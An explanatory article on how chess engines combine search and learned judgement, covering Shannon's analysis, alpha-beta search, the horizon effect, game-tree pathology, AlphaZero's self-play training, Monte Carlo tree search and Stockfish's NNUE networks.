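# Search and learning in chess-playing AI: how calculation and learned pattern recognition differ

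## What do search and learning mean in a chess program?

A chess program, or chess engine, is software that takes a position on the board and returns a move. The best programs overtook the best human players around 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Programs can choose a move in two ways. They can search, which means using the rules of chess to generate future positions and choosing a move based on what they find. They can also judge a position as it stands, much as a strong player can glance at a board and tell who is better. People wrote the rules for this judgement by hand in older programs, while newer ones use a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, that learns it from examples. The strongest engines now combine learned judgement with an enormous amount of search. Stockfish, the leading engine, can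 examine more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware. Some networks, however, play at master level without search.

### Why a program cannot list every line

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) worked out the size of the problem. It defined a position as the arrangement of the pieces together with whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which affects the right to castle), the last move (which affects *en passant* captures) and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move (which affects draws under the fifty-move rule). A ply is one move by one player, so a move by White and Black's reply make two plies.

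Chess involves no chance or hidden information, so every position belongs to one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. In principle, a program could classify a position by listing every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game, then working backwards from the results. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move and a reply give roughly 1,000 possible sequences, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives about 10^120. A machine that examined one sequence every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

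Faster hardware helps little because each extra ply multiplies the work by about 30. At 500 million positions a second, a program that examined every possible line would cover six plies in a second and a half but need about two weeks for ten. Storing an answer for every position is also impractical, since Shannon put the number of possible positions at roughly 10^43. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a short calculation on the pile sizes shows who can force a win, but nobody has found such a formula for chess.

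### Estimating a position and looking a few plies ahead

A program that cannot reach the end of the game has to stop somewhere and estimate. The tool for this is an evaluation function, a rule or network that scores a position without looking further ahead. Shannon gave an example that any chess player would recognise. It works out a total for each side and takes the difference:

f = (White's total) − (Black's total)

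A side's total starts with its pieces: 200 points for the king, 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. The program subtracts 0.5 for each weak pawn (doubled, backward or isolated) and adds 0.1 for each legal move the side has. The score is White's total minus Black's, so a positive score favours White. If White has a rook against Black's bishop but also has one isolated pawn, and all else is equal, the score is 5 − 3 − 0.5 = +1.5. The king is worth more than everything else combined so that the formula covers checkmate. Shannon offered the 0.5 and 0.1 values as rough guesses.

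A formula like this is misleading in the middle of an exchange. When White captures a queen, the count shows White nine points ahead, although Black is about to recapture. Shannon proposed applying the formula only to quiet positions, reached by calculating moves on the assumption that each side plays its best. In his smallest example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move that guarantees +1. This procedure, called minimax, works at any depth by alternating between White's best move and Black's best reply. Alpha-beta search, the method in most classical engines, finds the same answer but skips moves that it has shown cannot affect the result.

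Shannon described two strategies for deciding which moves a program should examine. A type A program examines every line to a fixed depth. Looking three moves ahead for each side takes about 10^9 evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move at a million evaluations a second, and the program may still stop in the middle of an exchange. A type B program follows forcing lines until the position settles and skips moves that look pointless. Human masters also search selectively. When the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked masters to think aloud over a position, one of them considered 16 lines and 44 positions in all. However, a selective program may discard a winning sacrifice because it looks like a blunder. Shannon thought type B was the stronger design, but he wanted programs to calculate far more than people do rather than copy them, because computers are fast and accurate but poor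 at recognition.

Early programmers followed Shannon, and according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, selective programs were more popular until the 1970s, when faster machines and better algorithms put full-width search ahead. *Computer Chess and Search* cites a playoff in which Belle, a deep searcher, convincingly beat Chaos, one of the last selective programs, as perhaps the best evidence at that time that depth more than makes up for missing knowledge. Most engines today are closer to type A but use some of type B's selectivity.

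### Where the judgement comes from

Shannon thought the main weakness of his design was that the machine would not learn from its mistakes, so a person would have to improve the program. He considered a higher-level program that would adjust the coefficients of the evaluation function based on the results of games, but judged the methods then available impractical. Modern learning applies that idea on a much larger scale. A training procedure adjusts a network's parameters, often millions of them, until its outputs fit a large body of examples, and nobody specifies which features the network should use.

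Chess networks usually produce two kinds of output, a policy and a value, and one network often supplies both. The policy gives each legal move a probability from the current position alone, which suggests what to play or what to examine first. The value estimates the expected result of the game. The *Alphazero Primer*, written by the developers of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), describes a value scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, with 0 for a draw. Lc0 predicts separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and in the simplest case calculates the value by subtracting the probability of a loss from that of a win. A position with a 60 percent chance of winning, 30 percent of drawing and 10 percent of losing thus has a value of 0.5.

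The examples can come from the program's own games, as they did for DeepMind's AlphaZero, which started from random play. They can also come from another program. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) trained networks to predict the scores Stockfish gave the legal moves in positions from 10 million human games. Training a network to reproduce the outputs of a stronger or slower system is called distillation.

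### Two separate choices

A chess program can use search, learning, both or neither, although people often treat the two as alternatives. Learning concerns where the program's judgement came from, while search concerns what it does when it is its turn to move. Each of the four combinations describes a program that exists or could easily be built.

| | Searches when it plays | Does not search when it plays |
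|---|---|---|
| **Hand-written judgement** | Deep Blue | A one-move program that counts pieces |
| **Learned judgement** | Stockfish, Lc0 | The transformers of Ruoss and colleagues |

Deep Blue combined a very fast alpha-beta search with an evaluation that used features crafted by grandmasters. Stockfish worked the same way for years. It moved down a row in the table in 2024, when the Stockfish team removed the last of the hand-written evaluation in version 16.1 and left the scoring to neural networks. Lc0 pairs its network with Monte Carlo tree search, which grows its tree one line at a time, guided by the network's policy and value estimates. The searchless programs in the lower right cell are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The version that Ruoss and colleagues tested most fully scores each legal move from the current position and plays the one with the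 highest score.

The piece-counting program is the easiest to build. It tries each legal move, adds up the pieces (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn), and plays the move that leaves it furthest ahead. It will take a defended pawn with its queen, because the capture gains a pawn and the program doesn't search the next ply, when the opponent can recapture.

Strictly speaking, this program does generate future positions, one ply deep, but by convention a program is usually called searchless if it never explores a tree of moves and replies. Ruoss and colleagues also follow this convention. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) illustrates the distinction because its users can choose how the engine picks a move. Its *Overview* lists a "policyhead" mode, which evaluates only the current position and plays the move with the highest probability, and a "valuehead" mode, which evaluates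 every position one ply away and plays the move that leads to the best one. Both modes can use a network that otherwise guides a full tree search, so an experimenter can turn off the search without changing what the network has learned and measure how much the search adds.

A "searchless" program does not search while it plays, but its training may still depend on search. The searchless transformers learned from scores that Stockfish had produced by searching, and AlphaZero's policy learned from the move choices of its own search. One engine can also learn from another's learned judgement. The developers of Stockfish 19, released in 2026, trained its evaluation on hundreds of billions of positions that they had rescored with a strong Leela network.

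Deep Blue became the symbol of calculation in chess, and AlphaZero the symbol of learning. Kasparov (2018), in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, credited Deep Blue's kind of success to minimax and Moore's law (the steady growth in computing power), and added that it dismayed AI researchers who had hoped for something deeper. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, reported that AlphaZero started training with only the rules and then beat Stockfish in a 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. When DeepMind published the full evaluation a year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, contrasted the learned network with the thousands of hand-crafted rules in Deep Blue and the Stockfish of that time.

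But AlphaZero searched too, so it belongs in the same cell as Lc0. In the 2017 match it examined about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, and its developers likened this narrow, guided search to the selective kind that Shannon had proposed. Deep Blue and AlphaZero therefore differ in how widely they searched and in whether their judgement was hand-written or learned. Comparing them doesn't show how well a program can play without search.

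### Ratings, puzzles and tablebases

Most comparisons of playing strength use Elo ratings, which take their name from the statistician Arpad Elo. Only the difference between two ratings carries meaning. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the formula gives that player an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. Equal players each expect 0.5. For a gap of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. For a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, and E is 1/1.1, or 0.91, which amounts to odds of ten to one. The expected score differs from the chance of winning, because chess has draws. A player who scores 76 points in 100 games may have won 76 and lost 24, or won 52 and drawn 48. Among engines the draws are often in the majority: Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, found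 that equally rated engines drew between 46 and 84 percent of their games, and more often the higher their ratings.

After each game a player's rating changes by a constant, K, times the difference between the actual and the expected score. FIDE, the international chess federation, sets K at 10 for established players rated over 2,400. Such a player gains 2.4 points for beating someone rated 200 points lower and drops 7.6 for losing to them. The formula fits real games fairly well, with small biases. In about 2.1 million games between strong human players, Berg found that having White was worth about 35 rating points and that weaker players did slightly better against stronger ones than the formula predicts. In nearly 100,000 games between engines, the weaker side did slightly worse than predicted.

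Chess ratings are meaningful only within a pool of players who play one another. *Chess rating systems*, a help page on the free chess site Lichess, explains that ratings from different sites or federations cannot be compared directly because they use different formulas and have different members. Even within Lichess, the largest network built by Ruoss and colleagues earned a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans but 2299 against bots. On a single scale, that 596-point gap would mean that the network should score 97 percent against itself. The researchers suggested that people resign hopeless positions while bots play on, that the two groups meet too rarely for their ratings to line up, and that bots may punish the network's occasional tactical slips more severely. The same caution applies to comparing engines with people. University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From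 Chess Data* (2024) counts only 13 human players who have ever reached 2800 on FIDE's list, while engine ratings run above 3600. Engines earn such ratings mostly against other engines, so although they are clearly far stronger than people, the size of the gap is only approximate.

A chess puzzle is a position with a known winning or saving sequence of moves, usually a tactical one, so it tests something narrower than a whole game. Lichess rates its puzzles by how often people solve them. Ruoss and colleagues used 10,000 of these puzzles, rated from 399 to 2867, to measure puzzle accuracy, the share of puzzles in which a program finds every move of the solution.

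An endgame tablebase is a database of the exact result of every position with few pieces, computed by working backwards from the end of the game. For these positions it is more reliable than a strong engine's evaluation. Shannon dismissed such a dictionary as unworkable for the whole of chess, but it is workable for a handful of pieces. *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) names two free and widely used sets, Syzygy and Gaviota. The Lc0 project checks positions from its training games against Syzygy and corrects its data accordingly, and researchers can use the same tables to find out whether an engine's move throws away a win.

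## How does an engine calculate, and when does calculation mislead it?

An alpha-beta search can find the minimax value of a position without examining every line, because one good reply is enough to rule out a bad move. Suppose White has three moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The table gives the evaluation function's scores for the resulting positions, from White's point of view.

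| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value for White |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 12, 8 | 3 |
| B | 2, ?, ? | 2 at most |
| C | 14, 5, 2 | 2 |

Black chooses the lowest score in each row. The program examines all three replies to A and finds that A is worth 3. The first reply to B scores 2, so Black can hold White to 2 or less there, whatever the other two replies score. White already has a move worth 3, so the program drops B without examining those replies. C takes longer because its first two replies score 14 and 5, and only the last reply shows that C is not the best move. White plays A, and the program has examined seven of the nine positions. During the search, it tracks alpha, the score White can already count on, and beta, the score Black can already hold White to. It stops examining a position as soon as the position's value must fall outside the range between them.

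The order of the moves matters a great deal. If the program had started C with the reply that scores 2, it would have dropped C at once and finished after five positions, which is the minimum for this tree. For a tree with b moves in every position and a depth of d plies, the smallest possible number of final positions is

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets round d/2 up and down. The formula adds up the cost of two proofs. To show that White can get at least 3, the program needs only one White move at each turn but has to check every Black reply. Aske Plaat's thesis *Research Re* (2024) calls the part of the tree that supplies this lower bound a min solution tree. To show that White can get no more than 3, the program needs every White move but only one good Black reply to each. Each proof takes three positions in the small tree, and they share the position that arises when both sides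 play their best, so the total is 3 + 3 − 1.

With 30 moves in each position and a depth of six plies, each proof takes 30^3, or 27,000, positions. The best case is therefore 53,999 positions, against 729 million for plain minimax. Perfect ordering lets a program search about twice as deep for the same work, but it requires trying the best move first, and the program doesn't know which move is best before it searches.

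### Getting more depth from the same time

Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, lists the main improvements that programmers have made to alpha-beta search, among them iterative deepening, transposition tables, and search extensions and reductions. Iterative deepening improves move ordering. The engine searches one ply deep, then two, then three, starting each search with the moves that did best in the previous one. In the best case above, the searches to depths one to five add about 31,000 positions to the 54,000 at depth six, which is a small amount of extra work for good ordering. If time runs out, the engine can also use the answer from the last search it finished, although the unfinished search may have begun to find a problem with that answer.

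Different orders of moves often lead to the same position. A transposition table stores the result of each search so that the engine can reuse it when the position comes up again. The table usually identifies a position by the arrangement of the pieces, whose turn it is, and the castling and *en passant* rights, and leaves out the earlier moves. A stored score can therefore be wrong when a draw by repetition or the fifty-move rule is near. Very rarely, two different positions share the same numerical key, so the engine can retrieve the wrong score.

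These two methods mostly save time. Engines gain much more depth from shortcuts that can change the answer.

Quiescence search follows Shannon's advice to score only quiet positions by continuing past the depth limit with captures and sometimes checks. *The Nature of Minimax Search* (Beal, 1999) describes the usual rules. The program searches every capture, stops when the side to move has none, and uses the plain material count if every capture turns out badly. Beal showed that these rules are a case of a more general principle, which is to stop searching where the direct score agrees with the result of looking one ply further. If each of these two estimates is wrong 5 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 0.25 percent of the time. Because it looks mainly at captures, quiescence search can miss a quiet move that forces mate or attacks two pieces.

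**Late-move reductions** rely on good move ordering. The engine searches the first few moves to full depth and the later ones less deeply, then searches a later move again at full depth if it scores surprisingly well. A quiet move or a sacrifice whose benefit appears only many plies later may not score well enough in the shallow search to trigger the deeper one.

**Null-move pruning** lets the side to move pass, which the rules of chess forbid, and then runs a shallower search. If that side's score is still high enough for a cutoff, a real move should do at least as well, so the engine stops searching the position. This reasoning fails in zugzwang, where any move makes things worse. With a white king on e5, a white pawn on e4 and a black king on e7, the game is a draw if White is to move, but White wins if Black is to move, because Black's king has to give way. If the engine lets Black pass,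 it wrongly scores the lost position as a draw. For this reason, engines generally turn off null-move pruning when the side to move has only a king and pawns.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue used 30 ordinary processors and 480 custom chips that generated moves and evaluated positions, which let it search more than 200 million positions a second (Carlini, 2026, *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*). It typically examined 20 to 40 billion positions before choosing a move. Schaeffer puts Kasparov's speed at two positions a second.

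Its evaluation combined about 8,000 features, such as king safety and rook placement, and the team set most of the weights by hand. Because the features were built into the chips, a more complex evaluation didn't slow the search as it would have in software.

Deep Blue's designers knew that an error in one evaluation could lead to a bad move, even after the machine had searched billions of positions. They therefore used selective extensions, which search some lines further than the rest. A singular extension, for example, applies where one move is much better than all the others. An error in that move's score passes straight up the tree, whereas it would hardly matter if the player had other good replies, so the machine searched further along that line before relying on the score.

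Carlini credits more than half of the gain in engine strength since 1996 to better programming, and the rest to faster hardware.

### The horizon effect

An engine misses threats that lie just beyond the point where its search stops. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named this the horizon effect and traced it to the way the evaluation function interacts with the rules for ending the search. In his example, reproduced in ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon*, Black's queenside pawns are about to trap a white bishop on a4. A person sees at once that White will lose the bishop. Early programs searched only about three plies, enough to see White make some other move, Black push a pawn to b5, and the bishop retreat to b3. The search ends there with the bishop apparently safe, but Black's next move, a pawn to c4, traps it.

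A deeper search can make the engine play worse in such a position. Suppose the engine now looks six plies ahead and adds a quiescence search. It finds that Black wins the bishop for a pawn, which leaves White two points down. But suppose White can also push a pawn to attack a knight, so that Black has to spend a move capturing the pawn. These two moves use up two of the six plies, so the main search ends with the bishop on b3 attacked but not yet captured, and White to move. White has no useful capture, so the quiescence search stops there and counts White one point down. That scores better than two points down, so the engine gives up the pawn. The bishop is still doomed on the next move, and if another pawn can force a reply, the engine will give that one up too.

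In 1992, Tony Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search* still called these delaying moves an "unresolved defect", as quoted by the Chess Programming Wiki. Extensions deal with many of them. If the engine doesn't count the pawn push or the forced capture towards its depth limit, the sacrifice no longer pushes the loss of the bishop out of range. But an engine that extended every forcing line would run out of time, and a slow plan made of quiet moves doesn't trigger an extension. Fortresses, in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely, are particularly hard because no fixed depth reaches the point where the stronger side gives up.

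### How search selects errors

The horizon effect depends on particular positions, but search has a more general problem. It picks the move with the highest score, which may be highest only because its error is the most favourable. Suppose White has 30 equally good moves, and the engine scores each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of half a pawn. The largest of the 30 errors is on average about 2.04 standard deviations above zero, so the move the engine picks looks about one pawn better than it is. With ten moves the excess would be about 0.77 of a pawn, and with two about 0.28.

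If the engine looks one ply further, it also considers Black's replies and gives each White move the lowest of 30 scores. This makes each White move look about a pawn too bad, but it also reduces the spread of the errors from half a pawn to about a quarter. White then takes the highest of these values, which offsets part of the shift and leaves the position looking about 0.6 of a pawn too bad. The result is a worse estimate of who is winning than the direct score, but a better way to choose a move, because a shift that affects every move equally doesn't change their order, and the errors that do change it are smaller.

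Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, in *Search versus Knowledge*, found the same pattern in a real endgame, king and rook against king. They took a database with the exact number of moves to mate in each of 28,056 positions, added random errors of a chosen size, and ran minimax searches of up to 32 plies. The errors were symmetrical at first, but after two plies the values were consistently too optimistic for White, who always made the last choice in this setup. Deeper search made the scores little or no more accurate, and sometimes made them worse. Once the researchers subtracted the average shift, the remaining error fell sharply.

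White then played out every undecided position against a perfect defender. When the initial errors had a standard deviation below three moves, White's play improved with search depth and then levelled off. With much larger errors, White could not give mate within 50 moves. Search could therefore make good use of a rough evaluation, but not of one that was almost pure noise.

Search is less easily misled in chess as a whole than in this endgame. Beal recalls an experiment that he and a colleague published in 1994, in which minimax search helped even when the evaluations were completely random. Selection probably explains this too. The highest of 30 random numbers is on average greater than the highest of five, so a side with more moves tends to get a better score, and having more moves is usually an advantage in chess.

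### When deeper search makes decisions worse

Around 1980, Beal and the computer scientist Dana Nau independently tried to prove that deeper search improves decisions, but both derived the opposite result, which researchers call game-tree pathology. Beal used a simple model in which every position offers b moves and is either won or lost for the side to move. A position is lost if all b moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. If the proportion of lost positions, k, is the same at every depth, it must satisfy (1 − k)^b = k.

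Now let the evaluation be wrong with a small probability p, independently for each position, and look one ply ahead:

- In a lost position, a mistake about any of the b moves makes it look won, so the probability of error is about b × p.
- In a won position with exactly one winning move, a mistake about that move makes it look lost, so the probability of error is about p.
- In a won position with several winning moves, the engine would have to misjudge all of them at once, so the probability of error is close to zero.

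Averaged over all positions, the error rate after a one-ply search is p × bk/(1 − k), where p is the evaluation's error rate, b is the number of moves in each position, and k is the share of positions that are lost for the side to move. With 30 moves, k is about 0.08, and each ply multiplies the error rate by about 2.6. If the evaluation is wrong in one of every 1,000 positions, a two-ply search is wrong in about seven of every 1,000.

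The model might simply be too crude, so Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, tested a game that people could actually play. The board starts as a square grid filled at random with ones and zeros. One player cuts it in half vertically and throws one half away, the other does the same horizontally, and they continue until one square remains. A one wins for whoever moved last. The natural evaluation is to count the ones that are left. Nau calculated how often a search would find the right move when one move wins and the other loses, and then ran the same test by simulation on a variant. In the variant he built the board from a chain of small steps up or down, so that each move changes the strength of a position only slightly. The results with 14 moves left to play were:

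| Plies searched | Random board | Board built in small steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% correct | 87.7% correct |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |

On the random board, searching twelve plies did no better than tossing a coin. One more ply gave perfect play, because the search then reached positions where the count settles the result. The evaluation also became much more accurate towards the end of the game, so inaccuracy there cannot explain the failure. Neighbouring positions resemble each other on the other board but not on the random one. Nau thought chess was probably closer to the other board, since a strong position usually leads to other strong positions.

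Beal reached a similar conclusion by adding one assumption to his model, that some families of sibling positions all share the same result. Two plies of search then multiply the error rate by b, the number of moves per position, times the share of won positions with only one winning move, so search helps if that share is below 1/b. Clustering of results within families makes such positions rare. With 16 moves per position, search helped if about 30 percent of families were uniform. Beal then counted real positions with king and pawn against king. With the pawn on the edge of the board, all moves led to the same result in 17,773 positions, compared with about 5,000 expected from a random distribution. The clustering factors were 0.7 to 0.8, well above the level at which search helps in the model.

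Judea Pearl, who had invented Nau's game, doubted that neighbouring positions in chess are similar enough to explain why search works. According to Sadikov and colleagues, he objected that one bad move can ruin almost any good chess position. He thought search works because chess is full of traps that end the game early, and positions close to a trap are easy to judge correctly. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, found some support for this. His program behaved pathologically when its evaluation recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised them at various depths.

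Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, argued that neither property is necessary for deeper search to help. When he gave positions real-number values instead of only wins and losses, deeper search helped even though neighbouring positions were unrelated. Near a balanced position, most positions are close calls, so a small error can make a win look like a loss. Further down the tree, many positions are clearly won or lost, and the same error rarely does. When he allowed only a few possible values, the pathology returned, because repeatedly choosing the maximum and minimum removes extreme values until only two are left.

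*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) summarises work that traces lookahead pathology, in which deeper search leads to worse decisions, mainly to three things: many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and a coarse evaluation. Chess largely avoids these conditions, because it has a moderate number of moves per position, most moves change the position only a little, and engines score in hundredths of a pawn. *Research Re* cites several studies of chess programs that found a strong link between deeper search and better play.

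Looking further ahead can lead to worse decisions, but only in particular situations. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found such situations in two chess endgames, the board game kalah and the sliding-tile 8-puzzle. They concluded that these situations are more common than researchers had thought.

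## How do the strongest engines combine search with learned judgement?

A deep search finds good moves only if its evaluation is reasonably accurate. The strongest engines now learn their evaluations mostly from the results of search. AlphaZero is the clearest example, and Lc0 uses the same method.

### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero uses one network for both its policy and its value. The network receives the board as a stack of 119 grids of eight by eight squares. These record the current position and the seven before it, the castling rights, and the counts that determine draws. The policy covers 4,672 possible moves, and the program sets the probability of illegal ones to zero. The network's parameters are random at first, and training then repeats these steps:

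1. In each position, the program runs a search of 800 simulations. The policy suggests which moves to examine, and the value judges the positions that the search reaches.
2. The program counts how many simulations went to each move and picks a move with a probability proportional to that count. It plays both sides this way until the game ends.
3. It stores every position from the game with two labels, the share of simulations that each move received and the final result.
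4. Training adjusts the parameters so that the policy moves closer to the shares and the value moves closer to the result.
5. The updated network plays the next games.

Silver and colleagues combined both goals of step 4 in one quantity, which training makes as small as possible:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + λ‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, v is the value the network predicted, π is a move's share of the simulations, p is the probability the policy gave that move, and the sum runs over all moves. The last term keeps the parameters θ from growing too large.

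Suppose the policy gives a quiet move a probability of 0.60, a sacrifice 0.02, and all the other moves a total of 0.38. The search finds that the sacrifice is better than the policy suggested. It spends 560 simulations on the quiet move, 200 on the sacrifice and 40 on the rest, or shares of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. If we count the other moves as one, the middle term of the loss is 1.38, compared with 0.75 if the policy had matched the shares exactly. The sacrifice alone contributes 0.98, so training mainly raises its probability from 0.02 towards 0.25. If the network had valued the position at 0.10 and the player then won, the first term would be (1 − 0.10)², or 0.81, and training would also raise the network's valuation of the position.

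In this loop, the network learns to produce in one evaluation roughly what took the search 800, and the next search starts from that better guess. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Lc0's training in the same way, as a network repeatedly distilling a stronger player made from itself plus search. The search can correct the network because it applies the rules, so it gives checkmates and draws their exact scores when it reaches them. Every game also ends in a real result. Early in training, these scores and results are the only reliable information, which spreads back from the final positions to earlier ones as the network's value estimates improve.

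The loop takes a lot of computation, mostly for the search. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the full account of AlphaZero, reports using 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games and only 16 newer ones to train the network. Training took about nine hours, and in the 2017 version it used 44 million games. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours, or about 20,000 chip-hours of self-play. The method also worked for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but with a separate network for each game. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

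Monroe and colleagues avoided most of this computation by training on a fixed set of games from an earlier Lc0 run, in which a network with 100 million parameters had searched 600 positions per move. The new network became stronger than the one that had produced the games. In early experiments, the trained network's strength was almost the same whether the games came from searches guided by an older type of network or by the new type, so the quality of play seems to matter more than the type of network guiding the search.

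### How the search chooses what to examine

AlphaZero and Lc0 use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The name comes from older programs that judged a position by playing random games from it to the end. AlphaZero judges positions with its value network instead. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position once, and the program passes the value back up the line, reversing its sign at each ply because what is good for one player is bad for the other. For each move on the line, the program keeps a running average of the values passed back through it.

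At each position on the way down, the program takes the move with the highest score under this rule:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the move so far, P is the probability the policy gave it, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number of those that tried this move, and c is a constant that controls how much the program explores. The second part of the score shrinks each time the program tries the move and grows slowly while it tries others.

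In this example, c is 1.5. A quiet move has a probability of 0.6 and an average value of 0.10, while a sacrifice the program hasn't tried has a probability of 0.02 and a starting value of 0.

| Simulations (N) | Visits to the quiet move | Score of the quiet move | Score of the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 5/21 = 0.31 | 1.5 × 0.02 × 5/1 = 0.15 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 10/71 = 0.23 | 1.5 × 0.02 × 10/1 = 0.30 |

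After 25 simulations the quiet move still scores higher, so the program does not try the sacrifice. By 100 simulations the sacrifice scores higher, and the program tries it. If the quiet move keeps getting about three-quarters of the visits, the sacrifice overtakes it after roughly 65 simulations.

Whether the search soon returns to the sacrifice depends on a single evaluation. If the network values the position after the sacrifice at +0.5, the score of the sacrifice rises to 0.65 and the search keeps going back to it. If the value is −0.4, the score falls to −0.25, and the program won't try the sacrifice again until it has run about 1,300 simulations. A training search ends after 800 simulations, so it never tries the sacrifice again, but a match search, at 60,000 positions a second, reaches 1,300 in about a fiftieth of a second.

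The policy's mistakes become serious when it gives a strong move an extremely low probability. The search would take about 450,000 simulations to try a move with a probability of 0.0001, or more than seven seconds at the same speed. Positions deep in the tree receive only a small fraction of the simulations, so the program may never examine such a move there. Training can make this worse, because a move that receives no visits gets a training target of zero, and the network then learns to give it an even lower probability. To counter this, AlphaZero adds random noise to the probabilities of the moves in the current position during self-play, so that the search sometimes tries moves that the policy rates as unlikely.

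If the network learns the shares from the earlier example, the formula in the next search uses a probability of 0.25 for the sacrifice and 0.70 for the quiet move. The program then tries the sacrifice on about the fourth simulation instead of sometime after the sixtieth. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, because one mistaken evaluation can give a move with few visits a high average.

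### Averages in place of minimax

Minimax tends to pick scores with favourable errors, whereas MCTS averages many scores. Silver and colleagues argued that averaging suits neural networks because their errors, which are sometimes large and unpredictable, tend to cancel out. If 100 evaluations had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the error of their average would have a standard deviation of only 0.02. In practice the errors are not independent, because the same network evaluates every position. If it misjudges a type of pawn structure, it probably does so wherever that structure appears in the tree.

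Averaging also makes MCTS slower to recognise a strong tactical reply. Suppose White plays a move to which Black has ten replies. Nine leave White slightly better, at +0.2, and one wins a piece, at −0.9. Minimax immediately gives White's move −0.9. If MCTS has spread its visits evenly over the replies, the average is +0.09, and White's move still looks fine. Once 80 of 100 visits have gone to the winning reply, the average is −0.68. A good policy shortens the delay by giving the winning reply a high probability from the start. Without one, the delay weakens play, and chess programs that used traditional MCTS were much weaker than alpha-beta programs.

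### Stockfish's small, fast network

Stockfish's developers kept its alpha-beta search and replaced its hand-written evaluation with a neural network small enough to run millions of times a second on an ordinary processor. They call this type of network NNUE, for efficiently updatable neural network. It came from shogi, and Hisayori Noda brought it to Stockfish in 2019, according to the Chess Programming Wiki.

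The first version has about 41,000 inputs for each side. Each input stands for a statement such as "my king is on g1 and there is an enemy knight on e4", and is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. A position has at most 30 pieces besides the kings, so no more than 30 of each side's inputs are 1. Each input has its own list of 256 weights. The first layer adds up the lists of the inputs that are 1, which gives 256 numbers for each side, and three small layers turn these 512 numbers into a score.

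A move changes few inputs. When a knight goes from g1 to f3, the input for a knight on g1 turns off and the input for a knight on f3 turns on. The engine therefore keeps the old sums, subtracts the list for the first input and adds the list for the second. With 30 pieces on the board, this takes 512 additions for each side instead of 7,680. A capture turns off one more input. A king move takes more work because all the inputs for that side depend on where its king is, so the engine has to recompute that side's sums from scratch. Alpha-beta search suits this method because it goes from position to position one move at a time.

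Stockfish 18, released in 2026, added network inputs that encode which pieces are under threat. These inputs make the evaluation more accurate, but a single move can change many threats at once, for example when it opens a line for a bishop. Version 19 removed redundant threat inputs and added inputs for pairs of pawns.

NNUE training is another form of distillation. The first networks learned to predict the scores Stockfish's own search gave to positions, whereas recent ones learn from Lc0's evaluations. The small network has an easier task than its teacher because quiescence search leaves it mostly quiet positions to evaluate.

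Stockfish 18 also corrects its network's scores as it searches. A method called correction history records how far those scores have differed from the results of deeper search in similar positions, such as those with the same pawn structure, and adjusts later scores accordingly. The network itself doesn't change, so the corrections help only in the current game, but the principle resembles AlphaZero's in that search results improve later judgements.

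### Speed and accuracy

The two designs make opposite choices about how much work to put into each position.

| | Stockfish | Lc0 |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Alpha-beta | MCTS |
| Network's output | One score | Policy and value |
| Hardware | Ordinary processors | Graphics processors |
| Positions per second | Over 500 million on the fastest machines | About 20,000 on one high-end graphics card |
| Source of training targets | Mostly evaluations by Lc0 networks | Lc0's own searches and game results |

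The gap in speed is about 25,000 to one, though this is only a rough guide because the hardware is so different. One evaluation by the transformer that Monroe and colleagues tested takes 7.6 billion operations, while the first NNUE network needed fewer than 20,000 multiplications. Today's NNUE networks are larger but still tiny compared with the transformer.

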